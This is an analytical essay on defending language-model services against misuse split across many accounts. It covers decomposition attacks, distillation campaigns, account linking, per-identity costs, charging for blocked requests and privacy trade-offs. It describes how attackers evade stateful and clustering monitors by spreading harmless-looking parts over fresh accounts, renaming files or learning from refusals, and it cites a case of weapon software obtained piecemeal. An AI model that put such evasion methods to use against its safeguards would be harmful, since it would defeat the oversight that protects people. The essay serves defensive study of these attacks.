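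The evidence against particular monitors is weaker than it looks in the table. All the matched requests opened with a long passage of background text that the original attack requests lacked, and four of the policies used a language model that read only the first 400 characters. The model never reached the question in 2,488 of the 2,491 matched requests in the held-out test. It also had only two billion parameters. TwinGate's encoders read less than 5% of a typical request, although a corrected version still blocked nothing within the two limits. A well-built monitor with a stronger model might do better than these adaptations.

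The perfect ledger avoids these problems because it receives the correct list of operations for every request instead of reading the text. It blocks any request that would complete a set. It stopped every attack when applied to all users together, but it also refused 22.3% of the matched requests. When applied to each linkable group separately, it refused none of the matched requests but stopped no attacks, because the attacker used a new group for every request. A hypothetical defender who also knew the coalitions would stop every attack without blocking an innocent user. This comparison is the strongest evidence that the defense fails because it lacks information about the coalitions, not because it misreads requests.

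In a test of whether the benchmark could detect a working defense, the word-pattern classifier limited the attack success rate to 8.75% on average, and matching to known operations kept it at zero. When attackers could try a second time, both rates rose to almost 99%.

The results also depended on how many innocent requests resembled the attack requests. On the unfamiliar tasks, with about 11.6 matched innocent requests for each attack request, every policy within the limits let at least 99.4% of attacks through on the first attempt and all of them on the second. When the ratio was one to one, the running-summary monitor let 40% of attacks through with one attempt and 84% with five. A stateful monitor may therefore slow attacks considerably when few honest users want the same pieces.

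In the paper's separate simulation with perfect knowledge of the operations, an attacker who always used the same style of request and account had a median success rate of 47.2% over 3,072 settings. An attacker who used Thompson sampling, a standard method for finding the best of several options by trial and error, reached 99.4% after learning only from its own approvals and refusals. Both had one attempt per operation in the final attack, so the difference comes from what the attacker had already learned. An attacker who knew every approval probability in advance would have reached 99.8%.

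### Cheap identities

An attacker needs only a handful of accounts. In the retry tests on unfamiliar tasks with many look-alikes, an undefended attack used 3.45 requests on average, each from a fresh group. At the US price for phone verification reported by the Cambridge researchers, that many accounts would cost about a dollar. Prices are high in Japan and Australia, which the University of Cambridge attributes to the cost of SIM cards and photo identification requirements.

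False accounts for language models are also available in large numbers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes commercial proxy services that resell access to its models by spreading traffic over networks of fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company as saying that one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and that new accounts replaced banned ones.

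But accounts that are easy to obtain may still be linkable. Anthropic detected one of these campaigns while it was still running, so the accounts must have left some common trace. Copying a model takes a lot of traffic, whereas a decomposition attack may need only four requests, which leaves a service much less evidence for linking accounts. The evidence that attackers can easily obtain many identities is stronger than the evidence that those identities have nothing in common.

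### Harmless-looking parts and innocent look-alikes

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) argued that knowledge is compositional, so a model can help someone reach a forbidden answer without ever stating it. Later experiments suggest that models answer most of the questions when a harmful goal is split up. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split 600 harmful goals into five neutral questions each and put them to eight models. About 90% of the answers contained no refusal, 7% contained a partial refusal and 3% were outright refusals. GPT-5.2 gave partial refusals 19% of the time, so a capable model does detect something in some of the questions. However, Liao and colleagues note that a partial refusal can still give the attacker useful material.

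Some harmful goals are harder to split. La Malfa and colleagues had one language model divide about 40,000 harmful requests into parts and another check whether the parts still added up to the original aim. They did for 38.8% of the requests. Unlike Sun's test, this one didn't check whether the answers would work together.

It is harder to establish whether innocent users ask for the same parts. Sun's group constructed their matched requests and acknowledge that public records of chatbot use don't show who shares answers. Their results show what happens at different levels of overlap, but they don't establish which level a real service faces.

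*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* tested a clustering monitor on harmless traffic that overlapped less with the attacks. The traffic came from records of coding assistants and web use, without a matched innocent request for each step of the attack. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of distributed attacks while refusing a request in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 55% at the same false positive rate. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 81% to 87% at false positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%.

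These findings are consistent with the proof, because a cluster of related requests is useful evidence when strangers rarely produce the same cluster, but they count against reading the proof as a demonstration that clustering is worthless. Testers who knew how the monitor worked could still delay a review by renaming files or changing the vocabulary, so that parts of an attack landed in different clusters. The designers then changed the monitor to search several related clusters, but they concede that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete parts of a task. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* had reported in 2025 that decomposition attacks often got past an earlier monitor of this kind.

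### Evidence and controls beyond the requests

The argument's fourth premise limits the defender to the traffic, but a service can try to obtain other evidence. For example, an assistant acting as an agent leaves a record of the files it opened and the commands it ran. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), monitors that judged an agent's actions could separate harmful from harmless records. For decomposition attacks, however, their first alarm fell within the harmful stretch in only 33% to 50% of the harmful records. The benchmark's records are also synthetic, and a defender cannot tell from an action log alone that two accounts share their results.

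Sun's group list several remedies, all of which add information or limit what people can do with the answers. Reliable identity checks would gather an attacker's requests into fewer linkable groups. They would also make regular honest customers recognizable, which would move the service towards the favorable case of persistent groups. But they would exclude people who cannot or will not identify themselves, and give the service more personal data to protect.

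A service can instead impose a barrier on each new identity, such as a deposit or a waiting period. Retries then require money or time, as long as the attacker needs a new account for each one. If every account cost $100, the average undefended attack above would cost about $345 instead of a dollar, which would discourage casual misuse but not a well-funded group. Honest new users would face the same deposit or wait.

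A service can enforce rate limits without learning who sent which request. *STAR* (2026) describes a design that lets each registered user authenticate at most K times per period and prevents the service from linking one authentication to another. Someone who registers N false users gets at most K × N authentications. Such a limit does little against a short decomposition attack, because four requests and a few retries fit within any limit that honest customers would tolerate. It would hinder the learning stage more. The attacker in Sun's transfer tests collected 2,048 approvals and refusals before settling on a method. With a limit of 100 a day, that would take 21 registrations for one day or one registration for three weeks.

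Authorization restricts certain capabilities to people with a reason to have them. For example, a company might prove that it controls a network before the service writes code to test that network's security. The service then doesn't have to infer the purpose from the wording of a request, but someone has to check the claims, and users with legitimate but unusual needs may find those needs hard to prove.

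A service can also control how people use its outputs. It could run the code it writes in its own isolated environment and return only the results, so the customer never has separate pieces to combine elsewhere. This might suit someone analysing a spreadsheet, but a developer who needs the code for a product would have to use another service.

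## What language model providers do with account histories

Sun and colleagues assumed that an attacker's accounts have nothing in common that the service can detect. But a provider sees information besides the text of a request, such as payment details, network addresses and timing. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have both described parts of their monitoring, and Anthropic has disclosed several large campaigns in which it linked thousands of accounts.

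### How long the records last

By default, OpenAI logs all use of its API. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of automated classifiers. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Anthropic has a separate rule for consumer chats that its automated systems flag as violations.

| Record | Kept for |
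|---|---|
| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs for its API | Up to 30 days by default |
| Flagged Anthropic consumer chats | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic's safety scores for those chats | Up to 7 years |

These periods work better against repeat offenders than against decomposition attacks. Two flagged chats a year apart can still be counted together, and the scores are kept for up to five years longer than the text. But the parts of a decomposition attack look harmless, so a classifier may never flag them. On OpenAI's API, a part obtained in January would normally be deleted from the logs before the attacker obtained the next one in March. An inventory like Magnet's would close this gap with very little storage, but the service would have to analyse every answer and keep the result after deleting the text.

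Anthropic's usage policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, lets the company slow down, suspend or terminate a violator's access, and block or modify the model's answers. This wording leaves unclear how many flags lead to a ban. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* also lets the company train its enforcement models on flagged conversations, so one customer's history can affect how the service treats others.

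### The campaigns to copy Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its model, Claude, through more than 16 million exchanges. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. AI companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms prohibit competitors from distilling Claude, and the company does not sell access in China.

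Many of the prompts could have come from ordinary customers. In one example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic became suspicious because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times, all directed at the same narrow ability.

Anthropic connected the accounts using network and payment records, the timing of requests, and request metadata. Other companies had sometimes seen the same actors on their own platforms. The evidence was detailed enough to trace some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. The connected accounts therefore had much in common, unlike those in Sun's proof.

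Linking the accounts was still difficult. Moonshot spread its traffic over several types of account, which made the campaign harder to recognize as a single operation. One proxy network mixed requests meant to copy the model with requests from unrelated customers. MiniMax also adapted quickly, redirecting nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic stands to benefit from these findings, because the three companies are its competitors and it cites their campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. None of the three had replied to a request for comment when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. OpenAI has given the findings some support by telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security.

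The copying continued after the bans. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) summarizes the distillation cases. The largest, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, over nine times the total in the February announcement.

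For some campaigns, the figures show how thinly the attackers spread their requests:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three companies in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Zhipu, over 17 days | Over 3.4 million | 273 | About 12,500 |
| Moonshot, over 10 days | Nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |

Zhipu's accounts averaged more than 700 exchanges a day, so a limit on each account's traffic would have hindered them. Moonshot's averaged fewer than six a day, which plenty of ordinary customers would exceed. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was secretly forwarding its own customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as its own model's. Because the requests came from real people, their wording would not have revealed Moonshot either, and a defense that looked at one account at a time would have had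 little to detect.

### Making accounts expensive

Sun's group listed identity checks as one remedy. These checks make extra accounts harder to get, and they link the accounts if an attacker reuses the same proof of identity. Trusted-access programs check particular groups, such as security researchers, and give them access that other customers don't have.

Anthropic responded to the February campaigns by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because attackers had most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. All three depend on a claim about who the customer is, so attackers can use them too if that claim is easy to fake.

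Phone verification alone would add very little to the cost of copying a model. At the American price that the Cambridge researchers found, verifying 24,000 accounts would cost about $6,200, or 0.04 cents per exchange. If each account cost $100, Moonshot's 5,380 accounts would cost $538,000, or about $1.80 per forwarded request, while Zhipu's 273 would cost $27,300, or less than a cent per exchange. Expensive accounts therefore mainly deter attackers who spread their requests across many accounts. A provider also needs traffic limits, which mainly affect attackers who use a few accounts heavily, because an attacker facing only one of these defenses can switch to the other approach.

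### Charging for refusals

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced distillers' harvesting of Claude's reasoning by around 90 to 99%. This reasoning, the text Claude produces while working out an answer, is especially valuable for training another model. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic controls how reasoning data moves across accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and restricts persistent abusers through bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries.

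The charges bear directly on repeated queries. Since 24 September, as Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports, Anthropic has billed for some blocked requests even when Claude gives no answer. Suppose every request costs c and each try independently gets past the safeguards with probability p. If blocked requests are free, an attacker pays c for each success, however many tries it takes. If the service bills for every try, the average cost of a success is

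c/p.

At p = 1%, repetition becomes 100 times as expensive. Attackers can't avoid the charge through query blinding or extra accounts, because it applies even if the service doesn't recognize that two requests are similar or that two accounts belong to the same person. The charge is less effective against someone using another customer's account, because the victim may get the bill. One of the hackers in Anthropic's September report used stolen API keys.

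Honest customers may also be charged for requests that the service blocks by mistake. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic claims a false positive rate below 0.1%. If this is a share of requests, up to one legitimate request in a thousand is blocked. A program that automatically resends failed requests could incur several charges for the same blocked request. Clubic adds that several developers had to change their software to comply with the new restrictions on reasoning data.

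### People who resemble attackers

An account history can make an ambiguous request look suspicious without proving what the user intends. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating text, modifying code or building a website, that can be innocent or malicious depending on the context.

The same problem arises in biology, where the stakes are higher. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes a grant application that Anthropic's systems refused to help write. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but Anthropic was concerned partly because they planned to do the work at a military research institute. According to unwire.hk, the people in Anthropic's five biology cases were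 working scientists, and the company could not establish that any of them meant harm.

Willison (2026) quotes a June announcement from Anthropic about hidden safeguards in its Fable 5 model that target people using Claude to develop competing models. The service makes the model less effective without telling the user, instead of refusing the request. An attacker learns less from this than from a visible refusal, but a customer affected by mistake will not know to complain and so has little chance of getting the error corrected.

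Anthropic estimated that these safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The share could be much higher for those organizations. If they account for nearly all the affected traffic and send as many requests as the average customer, the safeguards would weaken the responses to around 30% of their requests.

Linking accounts also reduces users' privacy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* repeats a social media user's objection that Anthropic had, in effect, announced it could easily identify anonymous customers. The kind of evidence that led Anthropic to DeepSeek's researchers could also identify a journalist or a whistleblower.

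When Moonshot forwarded its customers' questions to Claude, Anthropic received questions from people who had never chosen to use Claude. The forwarded material in these campaigns included working login credentials for a body linked to Russia's defense ministry. In Sun's terms, each fraudulent account was a linkable group of many unrelated people, so banning the account would also cut off their access to Claude.

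### Customers without a history

Some business customers do not want the provider to store their data. OpenAI lets approved API customers exclude their content from its monitoring logs under an arrangement called Zero Data Retention. The one exception OpenAI notes in *Our commitment to Zero Data Retention* is for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it must report by law.

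The provider then has no stored text to compare with later requests. Approval partly makes up for this because the provider knows who the customer is, but the customer may be a company whose app serves thousands of people the provider doesn't know.

OpenAI planned to begin introducing a replacement, Private Safety Processing, in September 2026. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* describes it as a system that looks for patterns across related interactions and returns only limited safety signals. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or under encryption keys the customer controls. This could help detect a task spread over several sessions within one company. Detecting an attack spread over two companies would be harder unless the signals contain enough detail to compare.

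If the title of a post on the discussion site Hacker News, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, is accurate, Anthropic has taken a stricter approach with its most capable models.

Providers can also reduce the loss of privacy by studying groups of conversations instead of individual users. Anthropic's *Consumers* help collection includes an article on Clio, a tool for analysing usage patterns while protecting user data. Aggregate analysis could reveal that thousands of nearly identical data-analyst prompts had suddenly appeared. But to ban anyone, the provider would have to link the pattern back to particular accounts, which gives up some of the privacy. Aggregate analysis would also probably miss a short decomposition attack, especially if the tool hides small groups to avoid identifying people.

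### Missed cases

Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. The cases show that account-level investigation can work, but readers can't tell from them how often it fails.

According to unwire.hk, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write software for guided rockets and missiles. It split the work over separate conversations so that no single prompt would reveal the whole project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked some requests but let others through. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic found no evidence that it had produced a working weapon. Anthropic eventually identified the operation, but a ban could not remove the answers the group already had. In another case, a surveillance system in Mali kept running after Anthropic banned its developer, because it used models installed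 locally.

A provider also sees only its own traffic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of their work. SenseTime, another company that Anthropic accused, reportedly bought records of Claude conversations from data vendors. A buyer like this sends no queries, so the provider has no history of it to search.

The claimed reduction of 90 to 99% has the same limitation, because Anthropic can count only the distillers it knows about. Suppose known campaigns collect 100 units of data and unknown ones collect 20. After new safeguards, the known campaigns collect five, but some attackers disguise themselves better and the unknown campaigns collect 60. Anthropic would report a 95% reduction, but the true reduction would be about 46%. There is some evidence that attackers adapt in response to safeguards. Zhipu first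 targeted the cyberattack abilities of Claude Fable, then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 when Anthropic strengthened Fable's protection. Clubic points out that the results come from internal evaluations and that Anthropic does not know how long the safeguards will hold.

Even with an accurate figure, it would be unclear how much the safeguards slow a competitor. A 90% cut to a campaign of Alibaba's size would leave the equivalent of 15 million exchanges, more than the 6 million queries that *D-ADD* estimated a good copy would need. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic measured reasoning data and *D-ADD* did not study Claude.

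The US government has made similar accusations, but they are not an independent measurement. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies, five of which are among the seven that Anthropic accused. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figures do not measure how widespread the practice is in China.

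An outside evaluator could estimate what share of campaigns a provider misses by running test campaigns without telling the provider's monitoring team when they would start or which accounts they would use. If the provider detected all 30 tests in a set of 30, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence that the provider misses fewer than about 10% of similar campaigns. This estimate would account for missed campaigns, which a provider's list of detected cases leaves out, but it would apply only to attackers who behave like the testers.
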